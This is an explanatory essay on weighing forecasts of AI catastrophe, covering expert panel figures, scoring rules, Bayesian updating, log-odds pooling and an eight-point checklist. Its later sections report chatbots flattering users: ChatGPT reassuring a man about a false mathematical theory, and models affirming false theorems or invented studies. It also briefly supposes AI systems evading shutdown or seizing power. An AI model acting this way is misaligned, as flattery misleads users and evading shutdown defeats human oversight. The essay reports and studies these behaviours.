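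AI 2027 therefore predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on benchmarks and revenue, and perhaps far faster progress on everyday research work. These grades cover only the scenario's early chapters. In one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone, and no prediction for 2025 tests the steps that lead there. Revenue and benchmark scores are evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but they would be the same whether or not engineers later kept that AI under control.

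### What the panel expected in mid-2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62% by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event occurs, there is an even chance that it comes by 2035, which for the experts implies a chance of roughly 31% by that year. The experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

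The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The table gives the experts' medians, which depend on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

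Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, at least 16 million times the 50 deaths that qualify as a major harm event. A headline that says experts expect an AI disaster would be true of the smaller event, but it would badly mislead readers who took it to mean the larger one.

Quoting "10% by 2100" without its condition would also be a mistake, since the figure applies only if progress is rapid. The fivefold difference between the last two figures may overstate how much slowing AI would by itself reduce the risk. Progress might be slow because governments regulate AI strictly, for example, and strict rules could also reduce the risk in other ways. Alexander illustrates the general problem with an election. A party might be more likely to win when the economy is already weak, so a forecast of the economy after its victory doesn't measure the victory's effect.

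The panel's next survey, in June and July 2026, covered benefits and gave no new figures for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected Americans born in 2100 to have a life expectancy of 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Someone can consistently believe both that rapid AI progress would probably lengthen lives and that it carries a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe.

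These are informed opinions from people who answer precise questions every month. It is harder to say whether their records can support a figure like 2%, because even excellent forecasters have earned their reputations on much more likely events.

### Records from the middle of the scale

The US intelligence tournaments that identified the first superforecasters deliberately avoided rare events, because questions so easy that everyone gets them right cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones. The organisers chose events that question writers considered between 10% and 90% likely, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. Over more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

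Tetlock and colleagues were answering the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called this research a "masquerade". They doubt that accuracy on ordinary questions is worth much if forecasters miss the rare event that does most of the damage. Tetlock and colleagues accept part of the criticism, writing that nobody had tested whether superforecasting methods work for extreme risks. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones, which is encouraging, but the finding covers forecasts anywhere below about 14%.

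They also make the good point in their own defence that a government cannot prepare for every disaster someone can imagine, from genetically modified crops to an accident at a particle accelerator. It relies on a judgment of probability to decide which dangers deserve money, and that judgment is harder to check when nobody writes down the number.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

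In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable". If they are right, we could not tell, even from a long record, whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each must make about a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts before there is a 95% chance that F has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion (10¹²) for the Brier score.

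To see where these numbers come from, call G's minimum *ε*, which here is 0.01. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below *ε*, and these make up a fraction *ε* of the total. On such events, F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is proportional to *ε*. Averaged over all events, it is proportional to *ε*², or about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck has a much bigger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a score at about 0.1 per question, so after *N* questions the average still varies by chance by about √(0.1 / *N*). For F's advantage to stand out, this must be much smaller than *ε*²:

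√(0.1 / N) ≪ ε²

The number of questions needed, *N*, therefore grows as 1/*ε*⁴, which is roughly 10⁸ when *ε* = 0.01. With the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to *ε*³, so *N* grows as 1/*ε*⁶, or roughly 10¹². These estimates leave out constants, and including them gives about two billion questions for the logarithmic score.

The huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". One of them may then get easier questions or luckier outcomes, and this noise hides the small difference in skill. But tournament organisers normally give everyone the same questions. F and G then make identical forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores on those, so that noise disappears from the comparison.

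Only the questions about events below 1% remain. On these, F's average advantage is about *ε*/4, or 0.0025 points, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about 0.0025. After *n* such questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025*n*, with a standard deviation of √(0.0025*n*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

0.0025n = 1.645 × √(0.0025n)

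n = 1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

One question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so F and G must share about 110,000 questions to have 1,100 about such events. That is roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. With the Brier score, they need about 80,000 shared questions instead of a trillion. An organiser who asks only about rare events needs only the 1,100. That number is approximate because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, and a more exact calculation gives about 1,400.

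G's exaggeration is also mild. The events that G puts at 1% have an average true probability of 0.5%. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is easier to catch, and no rival forecaster is necessary. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 299 independent events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of this would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

This is just below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The number of events rises as the stated probability falls.

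| Probability she gives each event | Independent events, none occurring, that reject it at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Testing a claim of 1% is therefore practical in many fields, but testing a claim of one in a million rarely is. Very low estimates are hard to confirm for the same reason. After 299 events without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said "one in a million" and one who said "one in ten thousand" will both look perfect.

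Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages people to exaggerate small risks because it penalizes confident errors so heavily. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the best strategy under this score is to report the average. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the average is about 1%. That is a hundred times her lower estimate, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability her beliefs imply.

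### The shortage of comparable questions

Some other fields have more than enough resolved questions to test low-probability forecasts. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million contracts from four prediction markets, where people bet on events in twelve subject areas. Events happened about as often as the market prices implied. If only one contract in a hundred were priced near 1%, there would be 10,000 of them, enough to test such prices even if many concerned the same elections. But good overall calibration can hide errors in particular areas, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential ones.

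The difficulty with AI catastrophe is finding comparable past forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this point. They describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because her record on elections is no evidence that she can predict alien landings. Likewise, 299 correct forecasts about coups or floods would be useful evidence that she handles small probabilities well, but not that she understands how advanced AI might behave.

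Some researchers have looked for substitutes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. According to Alexander, the institute already uses the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI systems forecast, since researchers can replay a game many times and count how often each outcome occurs. Replaying games could supply thousands of rare events, although skill at predicting a game may not carry over to the real world.

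The 2022 report also recommends reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of skilled forecasters try to predict each other's median answer. They get their scores within days, even on questions about the next century. The method rewards careful work when the forecasters have useful knowledge, but it cannot detect an error that both teams make. In 2022, someone who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold would have had a perfect reciprocal score, even though 2.3% was a very poor forecast.

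Testing such a forecast directly would take far too long. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance every year gets only one result a year, because there is only one world to observe. Rejecting her claim at the 5% significance level would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems of the 2320s would hardly be comparable with those of the 2020s.

Forecasters can build a record sooner on smaller harms. The FBI counted almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the panel's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. New figures come out every year, and a forecaster who keeps getting them right deserves more trust about AI-assisted fraud, and perhaps about a cyberattack that kills 50 people. Her record would be much weaker evidence of how well she can forecast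 800 million deaths, because that outcome would depend on things that fraud statistics don't measure, such as whether an AI system would try to seize power and whether anyone could stop it.

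## How far should one forecast move your own estimate?

Suppose a reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then sees a forecast of 70%. No track record can settle which estimate is right, but the forecast may still deserve some weight. How much depends partly on whether the forecaster gives reasons for the number.

### A source's word and its reasons

A reader who is given only a number can use it only as far as she trusts the forecaster, but she can check an argument or a set of data herself. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither explains the claim, a listener should believe the geologist far more readily. If both present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist's fame should hardly matter. An expert's opinion suggests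 that good evidence exists, so it adds little once the listener has the evidence.

This works only if she can follow the whole argument. Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes worthless, because a leading expert is more likely to know of evidence the argument leaves out. A commenter on the essay says a more common problem is that audiences often think they understand technical arguments when they don't, and popular cranks tend to explain themselves better than experts do.

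Most forecasts mix testimony and argument. Anyone who understands odds can find and correct the mistake in Robins's first calculation without knowing anything about him. But his 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness came from his own judgment, so readers have only his word for that number.

### Which of Goldman's tests still work

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust more: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

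He thinks track records may be the best of these, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day everyone in the city will know. A novice judging a forecast of extinction can apply this test only to the source's predictions about nearer events. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* suggests a partial substitute for this test, comparing a person's past confidence with the arguments available at the time. It holds that nobody in the early 2000s should have been very confident of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because the case for one still had significant gaps. This comparison doesn't require knowing the outcome, but a novice would struggle to make it without help.

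Credentials are less useful here than in medicine. They show that experts in a field think someone has mastered its methods, but no field has established methods for forecasting human extinction by AI.

Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But in the AI debate, almost everyone has something to gain. Company heads want investment, safety groups want donations, and writers on both sides want readers. A reader can fairly give less weight to unsupported statements from all of them, but having a motive doesn't invalidate their arguments.

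The remaining option is to weigh the arguments, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle an expert dispute by judging the issue themselves. Goldman suggests watching how the two sides answer each other instead. If one side rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, the first probably knows more, though he warns that quick, polished answers may only show practice in debating. This test doesn't clearly settle Barnett and colleagues' dispute with S.K., since each side had answers to the other's main points.

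A novice can still check the parts of a forecast that require no expertise, such as whether the arithmetic is right and whether a survey asked the question the source says it did. If she finds careless errors there, she has a reason to doubt the parts she can't check. This is the most useful of Goldman's tests for a non-expert source.

### Testimony and Bayes' rule

Goldman's tests help a reader choose between two sources, but they don't tell her how many percentage points to move. For that she can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds she started with by a likelihood ratio:

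new odds = old odds × P(source says this if catastrophe is coming) / P(source says this if it is not)

Suppose a commentator would publish an alarming number with probability 0.90 if catastrophe were coming and 0.85 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. A starting estimate of 5% is odds of 0.0526 to 1, and multiplying by the ratio gives 0.0557 to 1, or about 5.3%. If the second probability were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the new estimate would be about 5.6%, so the reader can tell without exact inputs that her estimate should barely change.

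The same facts can influence both today's forecast and whether a catastrophe happens. If advanced AI is very hard to control, a catastrophe is more likely, and people who study the technology may notice the difficulty now. A commentator who has no way of noticing it would make the same forecast whether or not AI is hard to control, so the likelihood ratio of his forecast is close to 1.

A more discerning source deserves more influence. Somebody who would raise the alarm with probability 0.60 if catastrophe were coming and 0.20 if it were not has a ratio of 3, which raises an estimate of 5% to 13.6%. To move from 5% all the way to the 70% forecast, the reader would have to think the source about 44 times more likely to say "70%" if catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

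The habitual alarmist's silence would be more informative than his warnings. He fails to publish an alarming number with probability 0.10 if catastrophe is coming and 0.15 if it is not, so his silence should lower the reader's estimate from 5% to about 3.4%. Habitual reassurance is as weak as evidence as habitual alarm. If a pundit would dismiss the danger with probability 0.90 if catastrophe is coming and 0.95 if it is not, his dismissal should lower the estimate from 5% only to about 4.7%.

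### Selection

These calculations assume that the reader would have heard the source's forecast regardless of the number in it. In practice, editors and social media users decide which forecasts reach her, and they tend to pick startling numbers because those make better headlines.

Suppose 500 people publish forecasts, and each has a 3% chance of putting the risk at 70% or more if catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it is not. If the reader picks one person at random and finds a forecast of 70% or more, the likelihood ratio is 3. But if a newspaper reports only the highest of the 500 forecasts, the chance that she reads a figure of 70% or more is above 99.9% if catastrophe is coming and 99.3% if it is not. The ratio is then about 1.007, and her estimate stays at 5%.

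She would learn much more from knowing how many of the 500 gave such a number. About 15 would do so if catastrophe were coming and about five if it were not. If the forecasters had reached their views independently, a count of 15 would have a likelihood ratio of about 700, but people who read the same books and posts rarely form their views independently.

### Repetition

Goldman shows why independence matters with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. When a second person agrees with a first, the second opinion multiplies the odds by:

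P(second agrees if the claim is true) / P(second agrees if it is false)

Both probabilities are conditional on the guru having already made the claim. A blind follower agrees every time, so the ratio is 1 / 1 and his agreement adds nothing. If he instead repeats 40% of what the guru says, whether or not it is true, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.4, which is still 1. His agreement counts only if he would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong, for instance because he did his own experiment or looked for flaws in the guru's reasons.

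Ten posts that copy one source therefore count as one forecast. With the alarmist's ratio of 1.06, counting them once raises an estimate of 5% to 5.3%, while treating them as independent raises it to 8.5%. The error is much larger when the source is more informative. If the original forecast has a ratio of 2, counting it once gives 9.5%, but counting it ten times multiplies the odds by 1,024 and gives 98%.

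People often make the mistake of trusting one source as much as several. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several. This happened even right after they had said that several sources were more believable.

Longer exposure seems to help people discount repeated sources. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) gave participants fictional news posts to read about genetically modified crops. Everyone read one post on each side, then nine more on one side, in three batches. For some participants every post on the majority side cited a different expert, and for others they all cited the same one. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups after the first batch, then kept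 rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one again. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had a similar result.

Each of those posts named the expert, which made the repetition easy to spot. Online, a reader may have to trace each story to its source. Connor Desai and colleagues mention a study of 45 blogs that denied climate science, 80% of which cited the same website. The articles by CBS News, McGreevy and Maxwell about a 10% chance of extinction also all reported the same post by Hubinger, so they count as one forecast.

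### Averaging log-odds

When a reader can't estimate how often a source would raise a false alarm, she can give its forecast a weight and take an average. One way is to average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and with a weight *w* on the forecast:

new log-odds = (1 − w) × own log-odds + w × forecast's log-odds

An estimate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and a forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. If the forecast gets a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is −2.57, which converts to 7.1%. The table also shows the average of the probabilities themselves.

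| Weight on the 70% forecast | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 37.5% |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds measure the strength of evidence, because multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio adds the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. The weight is therefore the share of the source's evidence that you accept on the logarithmic scale. If the source also started at 5%, moving to 70% implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 44. A weight of 0.5 accepts half of that evidence, which is a ratio of 6.7. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that shrinking log-odds is exactly right for a source that overstates them by a known factor.

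A weight of 0.5 might suit someone who has an excellent record on closely related questions and has seen important evidence that the reader has not. A weight of 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 1.5, might suit an AI researcher with no forecasting record. A celebrity with no knowledge of AI and no forecasting record might get 0.02, which gives a ratio of 1.08, close to that of the habitual alarmist. These weights are judgments, because we have no resolved forecasts of comparable catastrophes to estimate them from.

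The method assumes that both numbers describe the same event by the same deadline, and that the reader hasn't already counted the source's evidence. How to interpret the weight also depends on the source's starting estimate. If a pessimist began at 60% and new evidence took him to 70%, that evidence multiplied his odds by about 1.6, so a reader who started at 5% and accepted all of it should move only to 7.6%.

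Averaging moves the estimate too little when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. Together, their evidence justifies 94%, as Tammet and colleagues calculate, but any average of their estimates is still 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that weighted averages in general don't behave as if they collect information from the forecasters. For AI catastrophe, the smaller change is often sensible, since most forecasters have seen much the same evidence.

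A more serious weakness is that log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an unreliable source can move the average by any amount, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out. If a source with a weight of 0.1 says 99.9999%, the reader's estimate rises from 5% to 22%. If the source says one in a billion, the estimate falls from 5% to 0.9%. Averaging probabilities would give 14.5% and 4.5%. Anyone who averages log-odds should therefore cap extreme forecasts, so that sources don't gain influence by being absurdly confident.

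The right average depends on what the reader is unsure about. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the source knows the true risk to be 70%, and would otherwise keep her own estimate of 5%, she should average the probabilities, which gives 11.5%. If she thinks the source has real evidence but exaggerates its strength, averaging log-odds is better. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that a method that is equivalent to averaging log-odds on yes-or-no questions can agree with Bayes' rule under certain assumptions. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* say that averaging log-odds has done better on the forecasting website Metaculus, but that is evidence about ordinary questions.

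### Should a weak source count for nothing?

Some people would give a weak source zero weight, because even a small weight can be exploited. Anyone can publish an extreme number, and a hundred accounts with a weight of 0.02 each would together outweigh the reader's own judgment.

Scott Alexander extends this caution to arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he praises clever people for declining to take certain ideas seriously even when they can't refute them. This can be rational. Suppose a reader finds 80% of sound arguments about unfamiliar subjects convincing, but also 60% of unsound ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, so it should raise a 5% estimate to 6.6%.

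Ignoring weak sources is risky because one of them may know something. Two comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* give opposing examples. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The plain average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, so the tenth person should be ignored. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance and give odds on the order of one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the numbers can handle both correctly.

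But the person who looked up the sequence can show the others the database entry, and they can check it in a minute whether or not they trust him. A reader should therefore give almost no weight to a weak source's bare number but still be willing to check the reasons behind it. If the reasons hold up, she should update on them and give the number no further weight, because she has already counted what supports it.

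Nobody has time to check every argument, and some outsiders have insights that take months to assess, so this policy will miss a few of them. Giving outsiders' forecasts more weight would be a poor remedy, because it would also give more influence to those who have no such insight.

### A discounted forecast does not mean zero risk

A source that deserves no weight has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader returns to her earlier estimate of 5%, not to zero, as with failed prophecies. A ridiculous forecast of doom should lower that estimate only if the source is more likely to predict doom when no catastrophe is coming than when one is. A reader without an estimate can start from those of informed forecasters.

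How much the remaining risk matters depends on the decision. Tammet and colleagues use the standard rule that a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. For a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a precaution that prevents it is worth taking above a probability of 0.1% if it costs one unit, and above 10% if it costs 100. If each precaution only halves the risk, the thresholds double to 0.2% and 20%.

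On these figures, it makes no difference whether the estimate is 5%, 5.4% or 7.1%, because only the cheap precaution is worthwhile at any of them. It is worthwhile even for a reader who can only place the risk between 0.5% and 10%. Unreliable probability estimates are a much better reason to delay expensive measures and spend money on finding out more than to reject cheap measures.

Critics object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because they would risk only finite losses for the chance of an infinite reward. If the loss in the rule is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero, and any story about extinction seems to justify any precaution. In a modern version, called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward. The victim should pay unless her disbelief grows as fast as the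 promised reward.

The objection is a good answer to arguments that rest on the stakes alone, but it has less force against a risk of 5%, or even 0.5%, if there is evidence for the number. People buy fire insurance against smaller risks, and that isn't considered a Pascal's wager. Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. With a cut-off of 0.1%, a 5% risk would be rounded away if someone divided it into a hundred separate routes of 0.05% each.

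Pascal's wager has a weakness that also affects arguments for AI precautions. A different god might punish people who accept the wager, and a precaution might increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A pause in AI development might give researchers time to make the technology safer, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. High stakes magnify both possibilities equally, so anyone who recommends or opposes a pause needs evidence about which effect is larger.

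## What should a reader or a language model check?

To decide how much weight to give a forecast, a reader has to know what it describes and where it came from. The eight checks below start with quick ones that can be enough to decide and end with ones that take some searching. They are this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested whether using them improves people's judgment of forecasts. Someone else might reasonably merge or reorder them.

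### Eight checks in order

| Check | Pass | Fail | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Event and deadline | A stranger could say afterwards whether it happened | "Doom", "collapse" or "midnight" without a definition, or no date | Voids the number until the source supplies both |
| 2. Origin | The source says whether it counted cases, ran a model, asked people or made a judgment | An index reading or a correlation passed off as a probability, or no origin at all | A false probability is void; a number without an origin is a bare opinion |
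| 3. Inputs and ranges | The source publishes its inputs and shows how the answer moves when they change | One answer from hidden or fixed inputs | Widens the range |
| 4. Digits | The digits are no finer than the method can support | A decimal place on a product of rough guesses | Widens the range |
| 5. Correlation without the trend | The link also appears in changes, in comparisons between places or in new data | Two lines that both rise | Voids whatever depends on the correlation |
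| 6. Evidence against it | The source says in advance what would lower the number | Trouble and calm both count as support | Voids the number |
| 7. Graded record | Published scores on similar questions | No scores, or a few remembered successes | Lowers the weight |
| 8. Independence | The source has its own data or analysis | The source repeats somebody else | The two sources count as one |

A reader can stop checking at the first failure that justifies disregarding the number entirely, and keep the estimate she already had. Any arguments published with the number can still be judged on their merits.

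If a forecast fails only the third or fourth check, the reader can still use it as a range. Failing the seventh or eighth check does not change the range, but the forecast gets less weight.

The fifth check applies only to forecasts that use a correlation. The sixth needs some judgment, because some honest forecasters can't name any observation before the catastrophe that would change their minds. That is a smaller fault than claiming every possible outcome as support, so their numbers deserve less weight, but still some.

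### An alarming post

The following post is invented.

> Our World Instability Index has reached 87.3 out of 100. Since 2006 its correlation with AI capability has been 0.97. Our model now gives a 73.4% chance of collapse by 2031. If the next few years are calm, that will show this warning worked.

In a note, the equally invented author explains his model. The index had stood above 80 in 44 earlier months, and a "crisis" followed within a year of 37 of them. He multiplied this share by the latest reading:

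0.873 × 37/44 = 0.734

The post fails the first check because "collapse" could mean the fall of one government or the end of industrial civilisation, and "by 2031" could mean before that year starts or before it ends. If he wrote in December 2026, a deadline at the start of 2031 leaves four years and implies a risk of about 28% a year, while a deadline at the end of 2031 leaves five years and implies about 23% a year.

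The way he derived the 73.4% is a bigger problem, and rounding it to 70% wouldn't fix it. Dividing an index reading by 100 doesn't turn it into a probability. If he had scored the same conditions on a scale from 0 to 120, his method would have given 88%. The other factor, 37/44, is for a "crisis" within one year, but his forecast is for a collapse within five. The 44 months may also come from three or four long periods of tension, which would give him three or four past cases instead of 44.

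The correlation comes from 20 yearly averages, and two unrelated series that both rise can also reach 0.97 over 20 years. To pass the fifth check, the author could start by comparing the yearly changes. He has only 19 of them, so their correlation would have to be above about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He should also list what goes into the index. If it counts cyberattacks or news stories about AI, it partly measures AI itself, so some of the correlation is built in.

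His last sentence fails the sixth check because he says he will count a calm year in his favour, when it should count slightly against his forecast.

The person who posted the forecast has no record of scored forecasts, and ten accounts reposting it add no evidence. A reader who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% before seeing the post should still put it at 5%. AI might well destabilise governments, and if the post links to a good study of how that could happen, the reader can read the study.

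*The AI Doomsday Clock*, from the website INHUMAIN.AI, stood at eight minutes to midnight in February 2026. The site scores eight dangers from 1 to 10 and publishes the scores, which add up to 56 out of 80. It also lists events that would move the hand in either direction and states that the clock is not a prediction. But it doesn't explain why 56 points should equal eight minutes, and its "midnight" covers anything from mass deaths to a permanent surveillance state.

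The site also labels each danger's weight as high, medium or low, but adds the scores as if all the weights were equal. This matters little, since counting the labels as 3, 2 and 1 would raise the total only from 70% to 72%. It is more worrying that the page contradicts itself on an input, putting spending on safety research at about 0.8% of AI investment and, a few lines later, at about 0.27%. Readers can use the clock as a list of one group's concerns, but not as a probability estimate.

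### A reassuring claim

Suppose an investor says on a podcast, "The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01%. People panic about every new technology, and they have always been wrong."

He doesn't define the catastrophe or give a deadline, so his 0.01% is void for the same reason as the 73.4%. It is also a strong claim. To get 0.01% from failed warnings alone, using Laplace's rule of succession, he would need 9,998 comparable warnings that all proved false. Both problems are easy to miss because the number has only one significant digit and sounds like a modest way of saying "almost never".

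Suppose he then says he means an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. His number now passes the first check, and a reader can compare it with others. Even assuming slow AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2% in 2026, which is 200 times his number. He could still be right, but he would need a reason that the experts had overlooked rather than "people always panic."

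A track record could hardly support his forecast, because testing a probability this small takes about 30,000 independent events. If he also treats every accident as an ordinary software bug and every quiet year as proof that he was right, he fails the sixth check, just as the alarming author does. The reader goes back to her 5% instead of adopting his 0.01%.

### A careful amateur

The third invented forecaster is a librarian who has never worked in AI. She writes that she puts the chance of the same disaster, by the end of 2100, at "about 4%, and I could defend anything from 1% to 10%". She took the panel's medians of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and gave rapid progress a 25% chance:

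0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

She admits that she counted everything short of rapid progress as slow, which probably makes her answer a little low. She also sees a 20% chance that by 2030 evaluators will find an AI system able to copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. Finding one would raise her estimate to 8%, and not finding one by then would lower it to 3%. These numbers are consistent with her current estimate of 4%, because 20% of 8% plus 80% of 3% is 4%.

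A public forecasting site has scored her on 140 resolved questions, and she did somewhat better than its typical user. That record lends some support to her 25% for rapid AI advances by 2030, because the deadline is near, but much less to her forecast about deaths by 2100.

She passes the first six checks and part of the seventh. On the eighth, most of her number comes from the panel, so a reader who has already taken the panel into account should not count it again. Because she showed her working, readers can use her method with their own assumptions. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance would get 6%.

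### Research written with a chatbot

A chatbot can now produce an index with a formula and a list of references in minutes, so length and technical vocabulary no longer show that anybody did the research. In September 2025, a writer called eggsyntax warned in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made an important discovery with a language model's help.

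The New York Times reconstructed one such case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. The conversation began with a question about pi and led to a supposed new branch of mathematics that could break internet encryption. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the theory after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

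One case can't show how common this is, but researchers have measured models' tendency to agree with false claims. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. The best model they tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Each of these problems had a correct answer that a mathematician could check. Nobody can check a theory of global collapse that way, so there is less to stop a model from agreeing with one.

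References can mislead language models. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models using 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and invented references. The models hallucinated more often when a claim came with a reference, real or invented, than when it came with none. Invented references had the largest effect when the claim was true, raising the rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The journal's prestige made little difference. In a smaller test, reported in *The Spine Index* (2026), the website The Stochastic Parrot told 22 models that they were wrong, and some accepted a study the site had made up. This evidence is weaker because the site is machine-run, but it agrees with the larger experiment.

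Findings like these go out of date quickly. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reports that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models. Most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Gubailovsky, in a Russian news story about the same research, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that the newest models almost never invent references, but that agreeing with the user is one of three faults that have grown stronger.

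A reader checking AI-written research now has to open the cited papers to see whether they support the claim. In 2024, searching for the papers would often have exposed a fake because some of them did not exist, but in late 2026 they are probably real.

### Language models as judges

A reader may want to have a language model apply the eight checks. The model then has to notice when a forecast makes no sense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models notice nonsense, using 100 questions that contain real technical terms but have no sensible answer. One question is how much a company's quarterly profits vary with the font weight on its invoices, compared with the colours of its financial dashboards. Questions about how AI capability drives an undefined "instability" have much the same form.

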